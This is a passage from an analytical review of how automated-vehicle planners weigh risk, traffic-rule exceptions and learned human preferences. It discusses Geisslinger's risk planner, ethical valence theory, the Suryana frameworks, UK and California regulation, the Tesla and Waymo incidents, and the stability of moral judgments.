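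For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights on the three principles could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is good evidence that people use something like these principles when they see only probabilities and harms. The questions included no traffic rules or motives, so they can't show that the principles are enough for driving. The weights also varied widely between participants, and Geisslinger accepts that the average is a compromise and not a consensus.

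The average may not mean the same thing in the planner as it did in the survey. In the survey, a greatest harm of 1.0 counted as 0.4 worse than one of 0.6, which corresponds to a γ of 1. In the planner, γ shrinks the worst-off term to bring it closer to the other costs, so the weight of 0.35 counts for less there than it did in the participants' answers.

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger ran six versions of the planner through 2,000 scenes, some recorded from real traffic and others made dangerous on purpose. The table gives the total harm from all the simulated crashes. "Everyone else" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

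| Planner | AV | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixture with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish (AV's own risk only) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

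Counting risk at all made by far the biggest difference to the total, since even the selfish planner nearly halved it. Switching from the selfish planner to the mixture cut the total by only 2% but cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%.

Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the AV, but the table suggests that other motorists took on more of it than the AV did. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 1.91, while harm to the AV rose by 0.51 and harm to the remaining road users, mostly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07. A regulator might still approve because bodywork protects people in other vehicles, but they didn't choose to ride in the AV.

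These figures give little support for adding the fairness principles to total risk. The mixture did slightly worse than total risk alone for the AV and for everyone else combined, and only 0.08 better for pedestrians and cyclists. One crash can add up to 1 point of harm per person, so chance could easily explain a gap of that size. Protecting the worst-off did badly by itself, perhaps because a planner that ignores probability will accept many likely crashes to avoid a very unlikely one.

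The equal-weight planner in the 2023 article put pedestrians and cyclists at clearly lower risk than a selfish planner did, but crashes did about as much harm to people outside the AV under both planners.

The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect on total harm. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the mixture reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit ten times stricter gave 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulated traffic, which follows fixed tracks and will drive into the back of an AV that slows down. In a separate demonstration, an AV with no limit overtook a scooter despite oncoming lorries, while the same AV with a limit of 1 in 10 million stayed behind the scooter.

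The simulations couldn't test the responsibility principle because the other road users never react. Many of the scenes are also extremely hard. In a 2023 competition on scenes from the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36% to 50%. The totals are therefore useful for comparing planners but are poor evidence of how often an AV would crash on real roads.

### What later planners changed

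Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula and the first three principles, but not responsibility, to train EthicAR, the agent with ethical and selfish modes discussed earlier. The agent learns to maximize its reward while keeping its average ethical cost below a limit. Much of the computation happens during training, so the trained agent can propose one target position and speed without scoring hundreds of paths. But a limit on the average allows a few dangerous passes if enough low-risk trips offset them, which a limit on every path would not.

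That limit matters a lot because the reward is lenient about collisions. An agent earns 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those numbers alone, an agent that arrived on two trips in five and hit a cyclist on the other three would still score higher than one that stayed parked.

The agent also had an easier task than a real AV. Li and Okhrin assumed reliable perception. For pedestrians and cyclists, they gave the agent each person's actual path from the recording with random noise added, which is more information about future movements than any vehicle on the road has.

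Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the 2023 planner estimates risk only from the AV's point of view. An AV may detect enough room to overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in, but that driver doesn't know the AV is there. They also object that the planner ignores how a collision can be more severe for one side than the other. The second criticism seems wrong, since the harm formula gives very different values for a cyclist and a car occupant.

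Their own planner can minimise the AV's risk, other people's risk as they would estimate it, or the average of the two. Across 683 simulated scenes, minimising the average raised the AV's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with minimising the AV's risk alone, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk worked worst overall, because it put the AV in much more danger without consistently making the others much safer than minimising the average did.

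The average version also adjusted its driving to how predictable the AV was to other drivers. At a merge, it took a narrow gap when they could tell what it would do, and slowed down for a larger gap when they couldn't. This is sensible, but Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. A real AV would have to work out whether a driver had seen it, and a mistake could send it into a narrow gap in front of a driver who hadn't seen it.

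*Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), a thesis by another of the 2023 planner's creators, proposes a further decision model for hazardous situations and lists value-laden terms that engineers still need to specify.

### Claims of different strength

In ethical valence theory, as described in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), every road user has a claim on the vehicle to be kept safe, which is stronger if they would be hurt more badly. A valence is an extra weight on that claim, which reflects what the public finds acceptable. (The ADC model uses the word differently when it refers to positive and negative valences.) A "profile" is the rule that settles conflicts between claims. A "risk-averse altruist" profile, for example, favours the person with the highest valence unless this would seriously endanger the passenger.

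Expected harm here is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the change in a person's velocity and a constant for their vulnerability. When every available action leads to a collision, the AV can apply one of three rules, where w is a person's valence and h their expected harm:

- Utilitarian: minimise the sum of w × h
- Contractarian: minimise the largest weighted h, while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold
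- Egalitarian: minimise the sum of w × h × a variance, so that uneven harm costs more

No collision is certain in the three-person example, but its risks can be treated as expected harms. Suppose the cyclist has a valence of 2 and the other two people have a valence of 1. The weighted sum is 0.062 for braking, 0.033 for squeezing past and 0.028 for crossing the line, so the vehicle now crosses the line under the utilitarian rule. It would do the same for any cyclist valence above about 1.6.

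Under the contractarian rule, the AV must still obey the traffic code and must not endanger uninvolved people. The traffic code rules out crossing the solid line. If both remaining paths satisfy the threshold, the AV squeezes past the cyclist, who then faces four times the risk they would face if the AV crossed the line.

Evans and colleagues maintain that in normal driving, an AV can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. This is doubtful, because every time an AV passes a cyclist, it divides some risk between the cyclist and others. Their formula for ordinary driving seems more accurate, because it uses valences to adjust the penalty for coming close to each person.

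Valences are also easy to misuse. Evans and colleagues mention age groups and genders as possible criteria, though they warn against measuring people's popularity. German law would rule out using age or gender in an unavoidable crash. A valence for cyclists is much easier to defend.

### Whether the vehicle is a moral agent

Evans and colleagues argue that automated vehicles do not make moral decisions. They say that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, and that values such as dignity depend on history, upbringing and reflection, which nobody can reduce to a calculation.

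They illustrate what remains of machine ethics with a coffee machine that serves people without being asked. If it always serves young men and never old women, it discriminates, even though it has no notion of age or sex. Somebody therefore has to restrict what it does. An AV needs similar restrictions, and the designers, manufacturers and others who set them are accountable for them.

The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the strong claim that machines understand nothing. Someone who thought a car could reason morally would still want to know who had set the cyclist's valence. The argument also doesn't make the planner any less ethical in content, despite the chapter's title. Evans and colleagues themselves say that coding a moral theory is easier than choosing one and justifying it to society.

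### Where the estimates fail

Small errors in prediction can change who bears the risk. In the three-person example, squeezing past has the lowest total when the chance of hitting the cyclist is 2%. If the chance is really 3%, its total is 0.0255 and crossing the line is better. No planner can reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 3% chance after observing a cyclist for two seconds.

Some of the errors are systematic. Geisslinger's prediction network assigns some probability to places where a vehicle can't drive, so it underestimates the chance of a collision on the road. The planner also doesn't account for uncertainty about what the sensors have detected. If a car swerves to avoid something the AV can't see, the responsibility principle may assign blame to that car's driver for a reasonable manoeuvre.

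Injury is hard to predict because an AV doesn't know who is in the other car, where they are sitting or what safety equipment the car has. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than identical ones on the other side because someone is always in the driver's seat. Geisslinger corrected this by treating both sides alike.

The prototype ran too slowly on one core of a laptop processor. Each path took 1.1 milliseconds without the ethical functions and 2.7 milliseconds with them. At that rate, 250 paths take 675 milliseconds, but the planner must start again every 100 milliseconds. Predicting five road users' movements and working out where they could legally go took another 107 milliseconds. The ethical cost formula accounted for only about 0.1% of the extra computation, and nearly all the rest went on estimating risk.

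Faster code and parallel processing would save a lot of time, since the software can assess each path separately. Cutting the number of paths to 25 would also save time, but the planner can't choose a safe gap between the cyclist and the centre line if none of those paths goes through it. Geisslinger hadn't yet run the planner on a real vehicle, but intended to put the ethical functions on a research van.

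Engineers still choose the weights that probably matter most. The survey asked people how to divide risk, but not how much risk to accept for a faster journey. Geisslinger set the balance between risk and travel time by experiment while building the baseline planner and kept it fixed in all the tests. A planner could therefore divide risk exactly as the public wished and still take far more risk than they would accept.

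### What people weigh and the planners leave out

In ADC terms, the 2023 planner deals almost entirely with consequences. It has no term for whether the AV itself follows the rules, although its responsibility principle discounts the safety of other people who break them. In the moral judgment experiments, people were asked about the driver's conduct, which this planner doesn't assess. Ethical valence theory does better here, since its formula for ordinary driving includes a penalty for breaking the traffic code.

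Geisslinger and colleagues admit that their planner also can't account for motives, so it can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing an attacker. That is a good reason to keep r low for pedestrians, because the planner would otherwise discount the safety of someone most people would want to protect.

None of the planners has a term for fright or for the character that an AV's driving appears to show. Apparent character was the most consistent influence in the studies of everyday traffic. Tolksdorf and colleagues come closest to including fright, because their planner treats a cyclist who can't tell what the AV will do as being at higher risk. But a cyclist who sees the AV clearly may still be terrified by a close pass.

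Rule-keeping would be the easiest missing factor to add, but it would be hard to decide how large the penalty for breaking a rule should be. With equal weights and γ at 25, the AV in the three-person example crosses the solid line. A penalty of just 0.0015 for crossing would make it squeeze past the cyclist instead.

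## Deciding when a traffic rule may be broken

A penalty for crossing a solid line sets how heavily a planner counts that breach, but someone still has to decide which breaches the vehicle should commit. In many everyday driving conflicts, nobody's life is in danger and the only way past an obstacle is to break a traffic rule.

### A stalled lorry and a no-passing line

In Dubljević's example, a lorry has stalled on a road with a no-passing line. A strict AV that never crosses the line would wait until somebody moved the lorry. But a strict AV's behaviour depends on how completely its engineers have coded the law. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid double white line, if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. A strict AV programmed with the whole rule would drive round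 the lorry. The traffic code is a good place for such an exception because everyone else on the road can learn it too.

Dubljević's claim that utilitarian AVs would queue endlessly is unfair even to a planner that counts only harm, because waiting is also dangerous. Someone coming round a bend may hit the back of the queue. Suppose that driving round the lorry carries a 1 in 10 million risk of a death, and each minute in the queue a 1 in 100 million risk. After 10 minutes the two risks are equal, so if the lorry is likely to be there for an hour, the vehicle should drive round it as soon as it can. Only a planner that looked just a few seconds ahead would wait for ever. In a footnote to his terror-attack example, Dubljević allows that a more complex utilitarian algorithm might do better, and it might do better here too.

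The ADC-based vehicle may cross the line once the lorry's transponder signals a malfunction, if this causes no immediate harm. But the decision depends mostly on the signal, which the other two vehicles could use just as well. Dubljević assumes that the law would require transponders in ordinary vehicles too, but a fallen tree would still send no signal. The model also doesn't specify how much weight to give the line, and the vignette experiments gave conflicting results on this.

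All three vehicles have the same practical problem of seeing past the lorry. If the AV needs 40 m of the oncoming lane and drives at 15 km/h, it will be in that lane for almost 10 seconds, while an oncoming car at 80 km/h covers about 210 m. If the AV can't see that far, it may have to wait, whichever moral theory its designers prefer.

### Thirteen kinds of reason

The interviews with 18 AV experts about the cyclist and the double yellow line give some idea of when such experts would allow a breach. Suryana and colleagues first asked them what an AV should consider when planning any manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason. These include safety, legality and efficiency, as well as fairness, courtesy, comfort, local custom and emissions.

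Two of the 13 concern a human driver who must be ready to take over. They matter less for an AV, but they affected the predictions about the cyclist, in which five experts described the driver taking control and overtaking. Without a driver, the software has to either break the rule itself or stay behind the cyclist.

Individual experts judged some rules differently from others. One thought it irrational to stay behind the cyclist when the oncoming lane was empty, yet saw stopping at a red light with no hazard in sight as a sign of integrity. Another would let an AV exceed the speed limit to match the surrounding traffic where that was safer, but wanted it to obey the law at roundabouts even if local drivers didn't. Either expert's views would be hard to reproduce with a single weight for obeying rules.

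Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews:

- An AV must always put safety first.
- Where strict compliance gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, it should act pragmatically, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- It should obey the law by default, with carefully limited exceptions when a rule conflicts with a higher priority.

The phrase "fully maintained" is hard to apply. A strict reading could forbid almost any pass in the oncoming lane, because driving there adds some risk, while a loose reading allows any pass that looks safe enough. An engineer would need a number, such as the most risk an AV may add to save a minute.

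### Replanning after twelve seconds

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, turned some of these reasons into scores from 0 to 1. The passenger wants to arrive quickly, the cyclist wants to ride in safety and comfort, and the policymaker wants vehicles to stay in their lane. The software works in a loop:

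1. The planner searches for the cheapest path, counting its length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and compliance with traffic rules. Crossing the line normally costs so much that the planner treats the far lane as an obstacle.
2. A controller steers the vehicle along that path.
3. At every time step, a supervising module calculates the three people's scores.
4. If any score falls below 0.7, the module triggers a new search, in which the planner can temporarily reduce the cost of crossing the line.

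Each score stays at 1 until the vehicle exceeds what that person tolerates, and then decays:

score = e^(−0.2 × excess)

The excess is in seconds or metres, so a score falls below 0.7 once the excess reaches about 1.8.

| Person | Tolerance | Score falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 10 seconds within 12 m of the cyclist | After 11.8 seconds |
| Cyclist, safety | A vehicle no closer than 8 m | Closer than 6.2 m |
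| Cyclist, comfort | 5 seconds with a vehicle within 8 m | After 6.8 seconds |
| Policymaker | No part of the trip over the centre line | More than 1.8 m over |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. (The printed safety formula has a reversed sign, which would give a closer vehicle a higher score. The table uses the corrected version from the team's next paper.)

In simulation, a car without the supervising module stayed behind the cyclist, slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. By then the passenger's score was almost zero. With the module, the passenger's score triggered a new search after 11.5 seconds. The car then used the oncoming lane to pass the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

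The mechanism works, but its numbers imply some strange moral judgments. Every score uses the same constant, 0.2, so a metre over the line counts the same as a second of waiting beyond the passenger's first ten. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 m over the line and scores 0.70, just enough to avoid triggering a new search, whereas waiting twelve seconds behind a bicycle does trigger one. A regulator would surely want to change this constant, which Suryana and colleagues present as adjustable.

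The 0.7 threshold also can't show whether the new path is acceptable. On an ordinary two-lane road, any pass brings the car within 6 m of the cyclist, so the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 even if the car passes considerately. Suryana and colleagues say that the module only signals a conflict, and they leave the choice between new paths to later work.

### Why equal weights favoured the tightest pass

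A second framework scores the alternatives. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, based their scenario on a real case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which needs an attentive driver, stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, roughly walking pace, and the oncoming lane is empty. The AV can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each path gets a score:

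S(path) = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

The three F values are the policymaker's, passenger's and cyclist's scores, averaged over the whole path. The weights w add up to 1, and B is a balance factor that penalises unequal weights.

With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Putting enough weight on the cyclist changed the choice to the large-gap pass, and putting enough on the policymaker changed it to staying behind. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice abruptly.

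It is odd that giving the cyclist a third of the say should produce the tightest pass. The scoring formulas probably explain it. Assume that the cyclist's tolerance is still 8 m, and compare a pass at 0.5 m, with the car 0.5 m over the line, with one that is a metre wider:

| | Tight pass | Wide pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's safety score | 0.22 | 0.27 | +0.05 |
| Policymaker's score | 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.16 |

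The extra metre makes a great difference to a real cyclist, but the formula rates both passes as far too close and scores them almost the same. The policymaker loses three times as much as the cyclist gains. Averaging over the path also understates the danger, because it includes the calm seconds before and after the pass. An inspector who saw only the equal weights might reasonably think that the AV protected everyone equally.

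Suryana and colleagues note that some people, such as police officers, may see compliance as a yes-or-no matter. Scoring it that way could help the cyclist. Once the car had crossed the line, moving another metre over would not worsen the policymaker's score at that moment, so the car would no longer score better on that measure by passing close to the cyclist.

The balance factor, B, is supposed to prevent designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when someone has no weight. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives about 0.40, although the paper reports 0.487. But B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number. As long as everyone has some weight, it can't change which path the AV chooses, even if a designer gives the cyclist a weight of only 0.001.

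The framework looks more useful for inspection. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could score an AV's planned paths before approving the vehicle, without access to the company's source code. Authorities could also work backwards from a chosen path to the weights that might explain it. The team stresses that a high score for an illegal pass is not an endorsement of breaking the law.

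### What regulators ask for

The 2022 version of California's regulations, quoted in *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), is stricter than the experts' guidelines. A manufacturer must certify that its vehicle is designed to obey the traffic code except when a departure is necessary to enhance the safety of its occupants or other road users. Saving a passenger 17 seconds behind a bicycle would not justify a departure, but passing the stalled lorry might if the manufacturer could show that the queue was dangerous.

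Britain is still developing its rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an AV to be capable of travelling "safely and legally" before the government authorises it. Under the Act, an AV travels legally if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This allows for occasional mistakes, but the Act doesn't make clear whether an AV may break a traffic rule deliberately.

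The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, written so that AVs will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, proposes setting the standard at that level and no higher. The consultation describes this standard as higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. The draft covers five kinds of behaviour: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

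The draft has ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a sensible foundation. In late November, after MPs debated AV safety, the Institute of the Motor Industry called for mandatory competence for technicians who work on driverless vehicles, as Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*.

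The Department for Transport expected a United Nations regulation on automated driving with a similar "competent and careful" standard to come into force in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

The "careful and competent" standard is easy to support but hard to apply. Participants in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they could readily describe the behaviour they meant. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition based on someone who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Such a person would probably drive round the stalled lorry, but it is less clear what they would do behind the cyclist. A standard that lists obeying the rules, handling hazards and interacting with others doesn't rank these requirements when they conflict.

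Computer models of a careful driver don't settle when a traffic rule may be broken either. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe two models that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses as references. When other researchers compared them with human drivers, one generally reacted to hazards later than people did and the other earlier. Both models represent how someone avoids a collision, so they don't help with the driver behind the stalled lorry, who has no collision to avoid.

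### The industry's idea of good driving

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (four of the seven primary authors work at Waymo) propose a broader concept called "Drivership". They base good driving on what society thinks drivers ought to do, which often differs from what people expect them to do. Road users expect some drivers to be drunk, for example, but don't think any driver ought to be. Driving must be safe to meet the standard, but it can sometimes do so without being courteous.

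The concept also allows exceptions. It borrows from seamanship, where skill includes knowing when to depart from the rules to avoid a bad outcome.

However, the concept is least helpful where people disagree. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept that society has not settled some questions, such as whether drivers should use hands-free phones. Whether to cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist may be another. A company could choose whichever answer suited its vehicles, so regulators have good reason to decide such cases themselves.

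### Tesla's rolling stops

In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a function that let them roll through stop signs. The cars used FSD Beta, so they were not AVs, but the function is a rare documented example of software with a deliberate exception to a traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues use a similar situation, an empty junction, as an example of an everyday ethical conflict.

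Tesla described the conditions in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The function worked only at junctions where every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, have sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes related to the function. It removed the function with a software update.

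Skipping a full stop and passing the stalled lorry are both allowed only when no immediate harm is in sight. But a full stop also protects against mistakes about whether anyone is there. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the AV will roll on and lose the extra moment in which it might have detected them. The case for an exception is weakest when it depends on the same judgment that the rule is meant to check. Waiting longer behind the lorry, by contrast, does not improve the AV's view of the oncoming lane.

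The recall shows that engineers can write a precise exception and a regulator may still reject it. It doesn't show that the function was more dangerous than ordinary human driving, which includes plenty of rolling stops. The published conditions are a checklist and give no evidence of moral reasoning in the car. If anyone weighed convenience against the law, it was the people who wrote the checklist.

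### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo said that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's position. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the district reported more passes afterwards.

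A stopped bus, like a stalled lorry, is a large, stationary vehicle that may block the lane, and the road beside it may look clear. An AV permitted to drive round stationary vehicles therefore has to recognise when that permission doesn't apply. At a bus stop, seeing no child is poor evidence of safety, because a child may be about to step out from behind the bus. A designer who adds an exception for lorries should test it on school buses before using it on the road.

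These incidents also support the British plan to assess behaviour as well as outcomes. *Automated vehicles* cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A fleet can have that record and still repeatedly break a rule that careful drivers follow. Illegal passes that hurt no one don't appear in crash statistics, but a test of behaviour could catch them.

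In each pass, the Waymo car may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, applied the wrong rule, or applied the right rule but given it too little weight. These failures look the same from outside the car, so investigators would need its logs to tell them apart. The passes don't show that the software weighed a passenger's time against a child's safety. It would have made something like the trade-off that moral psychologists study only if it had identified the bus, applied the duty to stop, and still scored driving on as better.

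## Learning the judgment from human choices

Somebody had to choose the constant that made crossing the centre line by a metre count the same as spending a second behind a bicycle. Alternatively, engineers can show people pairs of manoeuvres, ask which is better, and let software work out the scores from their answers. This produces a reward model, a formula or neural network that can score any manoeuvre. Engineers then train a driving policy, the part of the software that controls the car's manoeuvres, to choose actions that score highly. Companies train chatbots in much the same way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

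### From a comparison to a score

The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R is the score. With only two options, this is the same formula as the multinomial logit model behind the Dutch weights.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to passing a cyclist wide and 0.4 to staying behind. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that 69% of people would prefer the wide pass. A rater then chooses staying behind. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to that choice, so it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. It would have been 0.37 if the rater had chosen the wide pass. The software adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, which brings the two scores closer together, and repeats this over many comparisons.

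A neural reward model can learn patterns that nobody wrote down, such as a broken rule counting for more when the manoeuvre is also dangerous. If raters see how each manoeuvre ended, the model can also learn an unwanted preference for manoeuvres that turned out well by luck.

The gap between two scores measures how predictable people's choice is, not how much is at stake. If 99% of people prefer an undamaged car to a scratched one, and 99% prefer an unhurt pedestrian to a dead one, both gaps are 4.6. A planner that multiplied these scores by probabilities would give avoiding the scratch as much weight as avoiding the death. It would help to have people compare stated risks. For example, researchers could ask what chance of a scratch people would accept to remove a tiny chance of a death.

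Training the policy adds another difficulty because the policy tries many actions, including some unlike anything the raters compared. If the reward model overrates one of these, the policy learns to take it.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to crashes that braking cannot prevent. Their agent is meant to take over from the normal driving software and keep straight, swerve left or swerve right, but it has not driven a car, even in simulation. It makes one choice in each of 200 scenarios. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the AV's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

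The reward has three parts:

total reward = 0.3 × safety + 0.7 × human preference + λ × written ethical rule

The safety part comes from a formula. The human preference part is a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the answers of two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied moral theory. They saw pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethically appropriate. The third part can penalise the agent for each pedestrian it hits, or take off 100 points for swerving into one, but it is off by default (λ = 0).

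Mbrice and colleagues describe the safety part as a set of hard constraints, but in a weighted sum the constraints are hard only if their penalties are large enough. They limit the learned score to between −3 and 3, so human preference can shift the total by up to 4.2 points between two actions. A safety penalty would have to exceed 14 to always outweigh human preference.

Mbrice and colleagues tested the agent against two written rules. Under the rule they call Kantian, the correct answer is always to keep straight. The agent learned this, which they say shows only that the training software works. Under the utilitarian rule, the correct answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. The correct action was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, keep straight in 60 and swerve right in 40.

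| Policy | Agreement with the utilitarian rule | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve left | 50% | All 200 scenarios |
| Always keep straight | 30% | All 200 scenarios |
| Trained with human feedback | 42.5% | 40 test scenarios |
| Trained without human feedback | 90.3% | Best point on the training curve |

The agent trained with human feedback therefore scored lower (42.5%) than a policy that always swerves left (50%). With only 40 test scenarios, this difference could easily be due to chance. But the agent did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

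This gap explains most of the low score, because an agent that never swerves left can get at most about half of the answers right. If the test scenarios had the same mix of correct answers as the full set, the agent got 17 of the 20 it could have got right without swerving left, so it followed the rule well in the other scenarios.

### What two raters can show

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent learned ethics "as humans live it". In their account, the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have reduced casualties, and the agent accurately learned these preferences. Their explanation is plausible because psychologists have found a similar reluctance to redirect harm in many experiments.

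A dislike of redirecting harm does not explain the agent's choices very well. Raters who felt it should have discouraged swerving in both directions, but the agent still swerved right. Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation. The utilitarian rule counts only pedestrians, so an AV that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians would usually be following that rule.

The paper also gives two accounts of what went wrong. The main text says the behaviour did not come from a failure of the model, but the caption to a graph of the rewards attributes the falling results to a reward model that overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences. If the caption is right, the agent may have learned something neither rater believed. Mbrice and colleagues could check this by asking the same two raters what the AV should do in the 40 test scenarios. If the raters often chose to swerve left, the reward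 model misrepresented them.

The agent could learn to swerve left when a formula replaced the human feedback and rewarded it for doing so. The problem therefore came from the feedback, either from the raters' views or from a poor model of them. The size of the improvement is less certain, because 90.3% is a peak during training and 42.5% is a test score.

Even a perfect model of these raters would describe only two people. Mbrice and colleagues restrict the finding to this pair in their limitations, but their abstract and conclusions refer to humans in general. The experiment does show that a preference term with most of the weight can move an AV's choices far from the rule its designers had in mind. Whether that is bad depends on the rule. If an AV scores low against a casualty count, that doesn't show that its choices are immoral, since many thoughtful people reject casualty counting.

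### Answers that change on retesting

Preference training usually assumes that a person would give the same answer if asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then asked them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% had moved to the other side of the rating scale.

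Similar changes appear when people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When one patient clearly had the better claim, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. In the larger of their two studies, the rate fell to 86–88% for controversial pairs, and only 5 of 52 participants never changed an answer. The changes don't seem to result from haste, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

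Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, not much more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the inconsistency within a person comes from the fitting, since even models of an imaginary person who always followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that 404 people changed their answers to repeated kidney comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. A Bradley-Terry model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. Its predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time.

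None of these experiments was about driving, and people may be more consistent about familiar situations such as passing a cyclist. But the same difficulty is likely to arise, because a reward model learns very little from easy comparisons, such as whether to wait five seconds or hit a cyclist. It learns more from hard ones, such as whether to cross the line after one minute or three, and people are less consistent about those.

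Instability matters even more with two raters. Suppose they hold identical views, but each gives an answer opposite to their view 15% of the time. They will disagree on about a quarter of the comparisons (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), and a developer could easily mistake this inconsistency for moral disagreement. A larger group would average out random slips, but not a change of mind that many people share.

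Developers should take some changes of mind into account. A rater who becomes more worried about cyclists after thinking about twenty close passes may have learned something, but one who starts ignoring half the details may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't distinguish these cases, so developers should repeat some comparisons on another day and ask people who changed their answers to explain why.

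### From crash votes to language models

Researchers were learning from people's choices about crashes well before the Ethical Decision Head. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine crash experiment. They estimated a set of weights for each visitor and averaged them. An AV would then choose the option with the highest total under the averaged weights, but only after every technical and legal solution had failed.

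With two options, the averaged weights picked the winner of a simulated vote 98.2% of the time. The voters were the team's own fitted models, so the figure shows that averaging the models loses little. It doesn't show how well the models represent the visitors, who had given only about 14 answers each.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) inferred more from a few answers by assuming that each person's weights resemble those of a wider group, such as a country. Respondents took longest over the dilemmas that were close calls according to the model's estimates. People choosing between kidney patients showed a similar pattern.

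Critics objected to treating the votes as a moral standard. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions "credible" but never say that this means ethical. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that survey data are being used in place of moral facts.

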